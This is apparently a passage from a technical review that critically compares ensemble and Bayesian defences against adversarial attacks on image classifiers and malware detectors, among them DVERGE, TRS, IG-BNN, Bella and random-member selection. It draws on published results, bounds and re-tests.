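| GAL, 3 members | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

The three-member DVERGE ensemble kept 2.2% accuracy at 0.03, even though its members shared almost none of their weaknesses. A white-box attacker can look for a single change that combines several weaknesses, one for each member, so it doesn't need an example that fools one member to work on the others. This is probably the most important result in the table, because all three methods rely on low transfer to produce robustness, and here it did not.

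The transfer results are much better, and the test was fairly strict. Yang and colleagues attacked each image in 30 ways, using plain ensembles of three, five and eight members as substitutes, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. But when they also trained the substitutes with DVERGE, the eight-member ensemble's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%, so about half of its apparent robustness to transfer depended on the attacker using plain substitutes.

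Ensemble size can't explain DVERGE's advantage, because going from three to eight members barely improved the plain ensemble's robustness. Adding members also makes shared weaknesses harder to remove. When Yang and colleagues trained five members on distilled images with perturbations limited to 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples built on one member still fooled one of the other members. They reduced the limit to 0.05 for the larger ensembles.

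### TRS and the limits of dissimilar gradients

A gradient describes the loss only very close to the original image, so an attack on one member can raise another's loss even when their gradients are perpendicular. Suppose that brightening pixel 1 by $t$ raises member A's loss by $t$ and member B's by $50t^2$, and that A's gradient points along pixel 1 and B's along pixel 2. B's slope along pixel 1 is zero at the original image, so the cosine between the two gradients is 0. But brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.1 and B's by 0.5.

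*TRS* (2021) formalizes this as a theorem. A model is $\beta$-smooth if the gradient of its loss differs between any two inputs by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. In the example above, B's curvature along pixel 1 is 100, so $\beta$ is at least 100. If the curvature were 2 instead, B's loss would rise by only 0.01.

The theorem covers targeted attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ on two models, $F$ and $G$. The probability that an attack makes both models output the attacker's chosen label is at most

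$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + \bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images. $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on a clean image, so a high value means the attacker starts far from the goal. $B$ is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and $\bar{S}$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients for any image and label. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

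The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. An attacker can best affect both models at once by moving halfway between the two gradient directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, this has about 71% of the full effect on each model. The term $\beta\epsilon^2$ accounts for the curvature of the losses, which the gradients don't capture.

To see how the pieces interact, suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 4 and $\epsilon B$ is 1. The bound on the probability of transfer is then:

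| Highest cosine similarity | $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$ | $\beta\epsilon^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 13.3% | no bound |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 11.2% | 68.3% |
| −1 (opposite) | 8.0% | 20.0% |

For the smoother models, changing the gradients from parallel to perpendicular lowers the bound only from 13.3% to 11.2%. Making models with perpendicular gradients four times less smooth raises the bound to 68.3%. *TRS* also proves a lower bound of roughly the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - \underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity. Models with very similar gradients therefore must share many adversarial examples, and this conclusion gets stronger as the models get smoother.

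The theorem is useful mainly as motivation for a training method. It requires $\beta$-smoothness, but a network with ordinary ReLU units isn't $\beta$-smooth for any finite $\beta$ because its gradient jumps. The theorem also requires the similarity to be low for every possible image and label, which nobody can check for a real network.

For each pair of members, the TRS loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

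$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(g_F, g_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \leq \delta}\left(\|g_F(\hat{x})\|_2 + \|g_G(\hat{x})\|_2\right)$$

The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. GAL instead rewards opposing gradients, which *TRS* argues would make the members contradict each other. The second penalty uses PGD to search around each training image for the point where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. Shorter gradients lower $B$ directly and also tend to make the network smoother.

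*TRS* tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and describes the drop in clean accuracy as negligible. The CIFAR-10 ensembles probably had three members, because the DVERGE scores nearly match those that Yang and colleagues reported for three. These are the white-box results:

| CIFAR-10 | One gradient step, 0.02 | 50-step PGD, 0.01 | 50-step PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
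| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty plus short gradients at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty had no robustness against PGD, even at the smaller perturbation limit, but it would have looked quite robust if tested with a single gradient step. Training for dissimilar gradients at the training images therefore seems to make weaknesses harder for a weak attack to find without removing them.

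TRS also beat DVERGE under transfer attacks with large perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.06, TRS kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble was below 6%. At a limit of 0.04, attacks rarely transferred between members in either TRS or DVERGE. They transferred more often between members in GAL, although its cosine term is similar to the one in TRS.

Diversity may account for only part of this improvement, because the second penalty also defends members individually. It shortens their gradients, which makes a network harder to attack even on its own. *TRS* reports that this smoothing contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty, but that both were critical to the final result.

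### The re-test with MORA

Yang and colleagues checked their white-box attack by running it for 1,000 steps instead of 50. The accuracy of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble at a perturbation size of 0.01 fell only from 58.0% to 57.8%, so the attack had converged, although an attack can also converge because it gets stuck before finding the most damaging perturbation.

MORA, an attack that Yu and colleagues designed for ensembles, addresses the two problems noted earlier for ADP, namely flattened gradients and gradients that cancel out. Gradients flatten when a member is almost certain of its answer, because its probabilities then barely change when the image changes slightly.

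Cancelling gradients can hide a weakness. Suppose an ensemble averages the raw scores of two members, A and B, and both have a margin of 0.5. At the original image, brightening a certain region lowers A's margin exactly as fast as it raises B's. The gradients cancel, so a standard attack, which follows the ensemble's gradient, is not steered in that direction. But the margins don't change linearly, and a larger step in that direction might lower A's by 3 and raise B's by only 1. The margins become −2.5 and 1.5, with an average of −0.5, so the ensemble is wrong even though B's margin has increased.

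MORA can find such a change because it reweights the members at every step, so the attack can concentrate on one vulnerable member. It also handles voting ensembles by replacing the hard vote with a very steep but differentiable function.

Yu and colleagues re-tested ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, and found that all the recent ensemble defences they examined had looked more robust than they were. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the standard one, Yang and colleagues had measured robust accuracy of 38.8% for eight GAL members and 56.5% for eight DVERGE members. The charts in the re-test go down to about 15% for GAL and about 40% for DVERGE. This suggests that GAL lost more than half of its apparent robustness and DVERGE a little under a third, so DVERGE held up fairly well at this limit.

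At a limit of 0.02, MORA left most of the ensembles with little or no robustness. In the original tests, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble had kept 26.3% at that limit. On CIFAR-100, a limit of 0.01 was enough for MORA to have the same effect on most of the ensembles.

MORA was also often orders of magnitude faster than the strongest existing attacks. The attacks it beat include AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, so even AutoAttack results may overstate an ensemble's robustness.

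### What adversarial training adds

DVERGE on its own was weak at the standard limit, so Yang and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They compared the combination with an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size and architecture:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
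| With DVERGE, 3 members | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial training, 8 members | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% | 9.6% |
| With DVERGE, 8 members | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% | 3.1% |

Adversarial training provided nearly all the white-box robustness at the standard perturbation limit of 0.03. Three adversarially trained members kept 48.2% accuracy under the white-box attack, compared with 2.2% for three DVERGE members. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 4 points with three members and 8 points with eight. It helped only with clean accuracy, small perturbations and transfer attacks at moderate limits.

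Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a small network that uses more non-robust features has less room for robust ones. They also show that changing the weight of the DVERGE term shifts the balance. In an ensemble of eight members, halving that weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness at large perturbation limits.

Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation limit is simpler and might produce the same trade-off, since it also tends to improve clean accuracy at the expense of robustness to large perturbations. Yang and colleagues trained their adversarial baseline only at 8/255, so we can't tell whether DVERGE does better than lowering that limit. I would want to see this comparison before crediting the extra clean accuracy to diversity.

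Later researchers mostly start with adversarial training and look for ways to coordinate the members. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, build adversarial examples that are hard for the whole ensemble and divide them among the members. An extra term in the loss targets each member's worst mistakes. This seems better aimed than DVERGE because the training examples come from attacks on the whole ensemble, as a white-box attacker's would. Deng and Mu report improvements of up to 17% over existing ensemble defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the typical gain may be far smaller.

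Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (Li et al., 2025) gives extra weight to images on which the members disagree, because such images tend to lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary. The method uses disagreement to weight the training examples and doesn't try to increase it.

The strongest earlier ensemble in their comparison scored 47.71% under AutoAttack, far below Bunzel's most robust single network, at 75.28%. This is unfair to the ensembles, since a ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights and the leading single networks are hundreds of times larger. But someone who wants the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier would still do better with one large, adversarially trained network than with any of the small ensembles above.

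## Combining SVGD with adversarial training

Adversarial training provided most of the white-box robustness when Yang and colleagues combined it with DVERGE. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) combined adversarial training with SVGD in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* and reported large gains over adversarial training alone. Their method, IG-BNN, trains ten networks on attacked images and pushes their weights apart. It adds an information-gain penalty, which compares the networks' disagreement on clean images with their disagreement on attacked ones.

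### Sampling from a posterior on attacked images

An ordinary posterior depends on a fixed set of training images. Doan and colleagues replace each image $x$ with an attacked copy $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$p(\theta \mid D_{\mathrm{adv}}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{(x,y)} p(y \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}}, \theta)$$

The attacked copies depend on the current networks, so this posterior changes as the networks learn. The convergence results for SVGD assume a fixed target and don't cover this case.

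The training loop is:

1. Initialise ten networks with different random weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images.
3. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within a limit of 8/255. Each step follows the sign of the average of the ten networks' loss gradients.
4. Run all ten networks on the clean and attacked images. Compute the average cross-entropy on the attacked images, plus the information-gain penalty.
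5. Update the networks with SVGD, using a kernel on their weights and multiplying the repulsion by 0.01.
6. Return to step 2.

The kernel uses the same wide bandwidth as Zhuo and colleagues, so two networks at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.61. If all ten networks are about that far apart, the other nine networks' gradients together get 5.5 times the weight of a network's own gradient in its update. The networks therefore share gradients heavily, even though they start from different random weights and one network's gradient may be of little use to another.

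The repulsion, however, is probably tiny. In the earlier rough example of ten networks with a million weights each, these settings would give the repulsive part of the update a length of about 0.00006. If the networks' gradients point in unrelated directions, the driving part is about 0.2, over 3,000 times larger. The real ratio depends on the networks, but this repulsion is unlikely to have much effect.

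### What the information-gain term measures

If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities from network $i$, the information gain for an image is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H[p_i]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The difference is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree, so it measures predictive diversity. The full training loss is

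$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log p_i(y \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \lambda\left|\mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right|$$

with $\lambda = 5$ for CIFAR-10 and 20 for STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

Doan and colleagues reason that a robust model should learn the same amount from an image whether or not someone has attacked it. But the penalty can't distinguish agreement on the right answer from agreement on the wrong one. Suppose two networks both give the right one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, so the clean information gain is zero. Three possible outcomes of an attack are:

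| After the attack | Probability of the right class | Information gain | Cross-entropy | Full loss, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is fooled | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One is fooled | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 3.04 |
| Both are fooled | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The loss is lowest when neither network is fooled, as it should be, but it's higher when one is fooled than when both are. Networks usually agree on clean training images, so the penalty probably discourages disagreement on attacked ones. This is nearly the opposite of ADP, which rewards members for spreading their predictions.

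Doan and colleagues acknowledge that the networks could satisfy the penalty trivially by becoming identical, and they rely on SVGD's repulsion to prevent that.

### The risk bound

Doan and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the error rates on attacked and clean images, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $R$. These are the error rates of one network drawn at random, which then picks its label at random according to its own probabilities. The bound is

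$$|R_{\mathrm{adv}} - R| \leq 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[r] - \lambda\left|\mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right|\right)\right]$$

where $r = \sum_c p(c \mid x, \theta)\log p(c \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}}, \theta)$. This quantity is never positive, and it is close to zero only if a network confidently gives the same answer for both images.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't justify the information-gain penalty. The bound is tightest when $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the bound also holds for a single network, so it can't explain why SVGD or diversity would help.

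The appendix replaces $r$ with the negative of a KL divergence and describes the result as a tighter bound. This is a mistake, because the replacement shrinks the right-hand side with no proof that the inequality still holds. Suppose there are two classes, and every network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked image. The error rates are 0.4 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.10. The networks agree on both images, so the information-gain term is zero, and the KL divergence is 0.020. The supposed upper bound is therefore 0.020, a fifth of the gap.

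Calculating the valid bound on images from one attack does not rule out a larger gap under a stronger attack. The bound also limits only the difference between the error rates on clean and attacked images, so a classifier that is equally bad on both satisfies it easily. Doan and colleagues say that the risk of misclassifying an adversarial example is now the same as for a clean one, but in their own CIFAR-10 results, accuracy falls from 83.6% to 50.2% under attack.

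More rigorous guarantees exist for linear regression, a much simpler model than ten deep networks. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also builds a posterior from an adversarial loss, and uses PAC-Bayesian theory to derive certificates that bound the error on new data.

### Results and ablations

Doan and colleagues used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and a smaller network for STL-10, which has 5,000 training images of 96 by 96 pixels. They compared IG-BNN with one adversarially trained network and with Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained Bayesian network that learns a mean and a noise level for each weight. They attacked each model with 20-step white-box PGD, using the average gradient for the Bayesian methods. The columns give the attack's $\ell_\infty$ limits, and 0.035 is slightly more than 8/255.

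| | Clean accuracy | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, IG-BNN | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| STL-10, one adversarially trained network | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| STL-10, SVGD without information gain | 63.6% | 54.2% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
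| STL-10, IG-BNN | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

At 0.035, IG-BNN beat the single network by 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on STL-10, and its clean accuracy was also better. These differences are large, but the table doesn't include variation between training runs.

The ablations are all on STL-10. Replacing Adv-BNN's method with SVGD raised accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.035 from 31.4% to 36.6%, and adding the information-gain penalty raised it to 48.2%. So more than half of the 21-point gain over one network came with the penalty. The penalty probably makes the members agree more under attack, so it is hard to credit the result to diversity.

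These experiments don't isolate the effect of repulsion, because going from one adversarially trained network to ten SVGD networks adds ensemble averaging, shared gradients and repulsion all at once. Separating these effects would require ten networks trained independently with the same adversarial training, and an SVGD run with the repulsion set to zero. The ablations include neither, and they also don't test the information-gain penalty without SVGD.

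In another experiment, Doan and colleagues reversed the penalty to make the networks respond differently to clean and attacked images. Performance got worse, but that doesn't explain why the normal penalty helps.

They also attacked individual networks at a limit of 0.015. Each network had 0% accuracy on the examples built against it, while the other networks classified those examples with high accuracy. If the test used only examples that had already fooled their source network, the 0% only reflects how the examples were chosen. Otherwise, the individual networks are far weaker than one adversarially trained network, which kept 46.7% accuracy on STL-10 and 58.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. They could be this weak because step 3 of the training loop attacks only the average of the ten networks. If so, the ensemble's robustness would depend on the attacker failing to combine the members'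 weaknesses, and MORA exploited this dependence in other ensembles.

The checks for gradient masking were mixed:

- Running PGD for up to 100 steps didn't reduce accuracy much below its level at 20 steps.
- Square Attack left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.035, against 50.2% for the white-box attack. So IG-BNN doesn't show the warning sign of a gradient-free attack beating a white-box one. Doan and colleagues don't give a query budget for Square Attack.
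- A single gradient step left 55.7%, so repeated steps did more damage, as they should.
- An $\ell_2$ attack left 83.1% at a limit of 0.07, but this is hardly a test. Spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that limit changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

### Malware detectors

The Adelaide group that developed IG-BNN applied the same idea to malware detection in 2023. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, by Doan, Yang and colleagues, trains detectors on SOREL-20M, a dataset of 20 million Windows programs, and on EMBER, a smaller dataset designed to be harder. The detectors take as input 2,381 numerical features computed from each program.

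An attacker who changes a malicious program has to keep it working, which makes realistic attacks slow to generate. Doan and colleagues instead ran PGD directly on the features. Every working program has some set of features, so a detector that resists all feature changes within a limit also resists every modified program whose features stay within that limit. This guarantee doesn't cover modifications that move the features further.

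One malware-detection study trained networks with SVGD on attacked features, without the information-gain penalty, and compared them with a single adversarially trained network. At an attack limit of 0.03, the SVGD detector scored 94.20% on SOREL-20M, against 93.31% for the single network. At 0.1, it scored 62.86% against 47.74% on SOREL-20M, and 78.03% against 64.00% on EMBER.

The tests on real modified malware separate adversarial training from the Bayesian method better than the image experiments do. One set had 7,137 viruses padded with 100,000 meaningless bytes, and the other had 1,001 programs from a stronger "greedy" attack. The table gives the share that each detector caught:

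| | One network | Bayesian network | One network, adversarial training | Bayesian network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 69.5% | 72.5% | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| Greedy attack | 74.9% | 83.1% | 91.8% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training raised detection by 17 to 27 points, and the Bayesian method raised it by 3 to 8. These sets contain only malware, so the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how many harmless programs the detector would flag by mistake. On ordinary data, however, the Bayesian detectors did better than single networks at low false-alarm rates.

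As in the image study, the comparison is between several networks and one. Doan and colleagues found that robustness improved with more particles, but it would probably also improve if the cause were ensemble size rather than repulsion.

### Bella: SVGD for large pretrained networks

Training ten copies of a large network is expensive. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, start from one pretrained network, freeze it, and give each member a small correction. For a layer with frozen weight matrix $\theta_0$, member $i$ uses

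$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + B_i A_i$$

where $B_i$ is tall and narrow and $A_i$ is short and wide. The width $r$ is the rank of the correction. A 768-by-768 layer has 589,824 weights, but a rank-4 correction has only 6,144. SVGD trains the small matrices, with a kernel that compares the full corrections $B_iA_i$.

For an ensemble of five CLIP networks, pretrained on images and captions, Bella reduced the number of trainable weights from 567 million to 1.84 million. Memory use fell from 8.35 to 4.50 gigabytes and storage from 2,222 to 439 megabytes. An ensemble of a hundred needed 5.19 gigabytes of memory.

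The Bella experiments also compare SVGD with ensembles trained without it, which the 2022 study didn't do. This table gives the clean accuracy of one network and of ensembles with five members:

| | One network | Full ensemble | Full SVGD | Low-rank ensemble | Low-rank SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.86% | 97.26% | 97.56% | 97.32% | 97.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.14% | 86.65% | 87.03% | 86.02% | 87.63% |
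| CAMELYON17 (tissue images) | 90.25% | 93.29% | 93.98% | 93.11% | 93.61% |
| DomainNet (photographs and drawings) | 69.75% | 82.96% | 83.66% | 80.34% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet | 76.87% | 78.93% | 79.36% | 77.29% | 78.24% |

SVGD beat the corresponding ensemble in every comparison, though usually by less than the reported uncertainty. The clearest gain was 1.6 points for the low-rank version on CIFAR-100. On LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, low-rank SVGD raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 91.59% to 92.46%, while the low-rank ensemble scored 91.20%.

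The robustness evidence is much weaker. Doan and colleagues tested only one attack on CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method, and Bella resisted it better than a single network did. Full SVGD and full ensembles did slightly better than Bella, which the group attributes to greater weight diversity. But the fast gradient sign method takes only one gradient step, which makes it a poor test. At a limit of 0.3, the group's own malware detector scored 92.20% under a one-step attack but 30.79% under repeated PGD.

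*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent low-rank method, does not use SVGD. It learns one continuous distribution over low-rank weights, starting from random initialization, so it doesn't depend on a good pretrained network. It needs one forward and backward pass per batch, whereas Bella needs one for each ensemble member.

### Why averaging might cancel the gradient

The evidence for Bayesian robustness so far has been experimental. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument that doesn't involve adversarial training. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the loss gradient averaged over the posterior is exactly zero at the data, so a gradient-based attacker has no direction to follow.

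The argument assumes that natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training reduces the loss to zero everywhere on that surface. The loss then has no slope along the surface, so any remaining gradient must point away from it.

The data don't determine what the network does off the surface. For every network whose gradient in the directions leading off the surface is $v$, Carbone and colleagues construct another that makes the same predictions on the surface but has gradient $-v$ in those directions. The two fit the data equally well, so with an uninformative prior they get equal posterior weight, and these gradients cancel.

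This requires infinite data, fully trained and extremely large networks, a smooth data surface, an uninformative prior and the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect averaging to provide considerable protection in practice. In their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the average gradient shrank as they sampled more networks.

A smaller gradient isn't much protection by itself. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so dividing the whole gradient by a thousand doesn't change the attack unless the computer rounds components to zero. If the gradients of ten networks point in random directions, their average is still about a third as long as one network's gradient.

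Adversarial examples can exist even when the gradients cancel exactly at the original image. As with the ensembles that MORA attacked, a larger step can still fool the average. The theorem covers points on the data surface, but PGD with a random start begins off that surface, where the gradients need not cancel.

The theorem also doesn't explain IG-BNN very well. Adversarial training adds data off the natural-image surface, so two networks with opposite behaviour there would no longer fit the data equally well. Carbone and colleagues show that if the data fill the whole neighbourhood of an image, even a single idealised network resists gradient-based attacks in that neighbourhood.

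### Testing Bayesian networks with stronger attacks

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found errors in the attacks. They re-tested the MNIST results of Carbone and colleagues and of the follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The code for those results applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. It also averaged gradients in a way that, when scores were very large, produced zero gradients for many images.

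| MNIST | Reported, one step | Corrected, one step | Reported, PGD | Corrected, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The apparent protection was gradient masking caused by the test code. Feng and colleagues dispute only the experiments offered in support of the theorem, not the theorem.

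They then trained new networks with four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo; Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units; variational inference on weights; and variational inference on functions. SVGD was not among them. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 networks and a limit of 8/255, the results were:

| | Clean accuracy | One step | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
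| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference on weights | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Variational inference on functions | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

The best Bayesian method looked almost twice as robust as the ordinary network under a one-step attack, but the advantage nearly disappeared under PGD. The same could easily happen to Bella's one-step result.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo required too much computation for ResNet-18. On MNIST, a small network trained with it had 0.57% accuracy under PGD, so approximating the posterior better didn't help there. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would behave differently.

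Uncertainty wasn't a reliable way to detect the attacks either. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. They scored each method by its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. Random rejection scores about 50%. Against an attack that also lowered uncertainty, the three methods tested on CIFAR-10 scored about 20%, so they mostly rejected clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better on MNIST, at 60%. These results are relevant to the Adelaide group's later malware work, *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware for Free* (2024), which turns to detecting attacks.

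Feng and colleagues tested networks without adversarial training, so none of this refutes IG-BNN. They do criticise earlier attempts to combine Bayesian neural networks with adversarial training, including the 2022 SVGD study, for departing from proper Bayesian inference and measuring only accuracy.

One of their recommendations applies directly to that study. They advise attacking the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the members' losses. If $p_i$ is now just the probability that member $i$ gives the right class, the two gradients are

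$$-\frac{1}{n\bar{p}}\sum_i \nabla p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$. Suppose member A still gives the right class 0.80 and member B gives it 0.05. The first attack weights the slopes of the two probabilities equally. The second gives B's slope 16 times as much weight as A's, although B is already fooled and A is what keeps the ensemble right.

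Doan and colleagues used the second attack in both training and testing. For one network the two attacks are identical, so a weakness in the averaged version would inflate the scores of IG-BNN and Adv-BNN but not that of the single adversarially trained network. Some of the 19-point lead on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the attack. Re-running PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction would show how much, and it would take little compute.

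## Answering each query with a random member of an SVGD-trained set

IG-BNN averages the outputs of its ten networks, so an attacker who sends the same image twice gets the same scores. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, Viet Quoc Vo kept the SVGD training but sent each query to one randomly chosen network, or to a small random group whose outputs were averaged. He aimed the defence at score-based attacks, which compare the scores from different queries. To keep clean accuracy high, he left out adversarial training and the information-gain penalty.

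The defence takes up one chapter of the thesis. Vo's publication list and his University of Adelaide profile include several papers on attacks but no later paper on this defence. A project page, *Diffusing Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, describes the same idea and marks it as in progress. The thesis is therefore the main evidence for the defence.

### Two hypotheses and a random draw

Vo's first hypothesis is that answers from randomly chosen networks will vary enough to mislead a score-based attacker. His second is that a Bayesian training method can supply accurate networks that compute different functions, so the answers can vary with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The first hypothesis could be true even if the second is false, since randomness might work with any collection of networks.

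For each query, the defence draws $m$ of the $K$ members, averages their raw scores and applies the softmax function:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{k_j}(x)\right]$$

Each index $k_j$ is drawn independently at random from 1 to $K$, so the same member can come up more than once. With ten members and five draws, one query might use members 2, 3, 3, 7 and 9, and its average would count member 3 twice. The next query might use members 1, 4, 6, 6 and 10.

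The main alternative defence, from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), adds random noise to each input before a single network classifies it. Too much noise makes the network misclassify ordinary images. Random model selection doesn't change the image, so its accuracy on ordinary images depends only on how accurate the members are.

### How much harder does the attack become?

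Vo estimates that when a random member answers each query, an attacker has a probability of about $1/K^T$ of following a sequence of gradients that leads to a strong attack. $K$ is the number of members, and $T$ is the average number of queries needed to attack a single network. With ten members and 100 queries, the probability is $10^{-100}$, so the attack would essentially never work.

This estimate assumes that only one sequence of members lets the attack succeed, but many sequences can. If all ten members were exact copies of one network, random selection would make the attack no harder, yet the formula would still give $10^{-100}$. The formula does not include any measure of how different the members are, although the whole defence relies on those differences.

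Suppose three members share a weakness. Their margins on an image are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and the attacker proposes a coloured square that lowers each margin by 0.20, to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Every new margin is lower than every old one, so the attacker keeps the square whichever members answer the two queries. Under the lock picture, this step would have a probability of 1/9.

Random selection interferes much more with small improvements. If a square lowers each margin by only 0.02, the new margins are 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53, and the margin appears to fall in six of the nine equally likely pairings of an old answer with a new one. If a square raises each margin by 0.02, the margin still appears to fall in three of the nine, so the attacker sometimes keeps a change that makes the attack worse.

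Random search can also stall after one lucky answer, even when most of its proposals are good. Square Attack compares each new proposal with the lowest margin it has seen so far. Suppose the most vulnerable member answered last time and set that minimum at 0.45. The attacker will now keep the 0.02 improvement only if the same member answers again, which happens one time in three.

Attacks that estimate slopes are disrupted even more, because dividing by a small step size magnifies disagreement between the members. In all these cases, the disruption depends on the size of the real change compared with the spread between members. An attacker can also average repeated answers to reduce that spread, which the $1/K^T$ estimate does not account for.

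The estimate also doesn't fit Vo's own experiments. When one of ten independently trained CIFAR-10 networks was picked at random to answer each query, the networks misclassified the attacked images 45% of the time at the largest perturbation limit.

### Training members that can work alone

Vo's version of the SVGD update for member $k$ is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\kappa(\theta_k, \theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\kappa(\theta_k, \theta_i)\right]$$

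where $\kappa$ is the kernel and $\ell_i$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy loss. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the repulsion counts against the loss.

Vo based the initial loss on the cross-entropy of the set's averaged raw scores. This caused a serious problem because the average can be right when most members are wrong.

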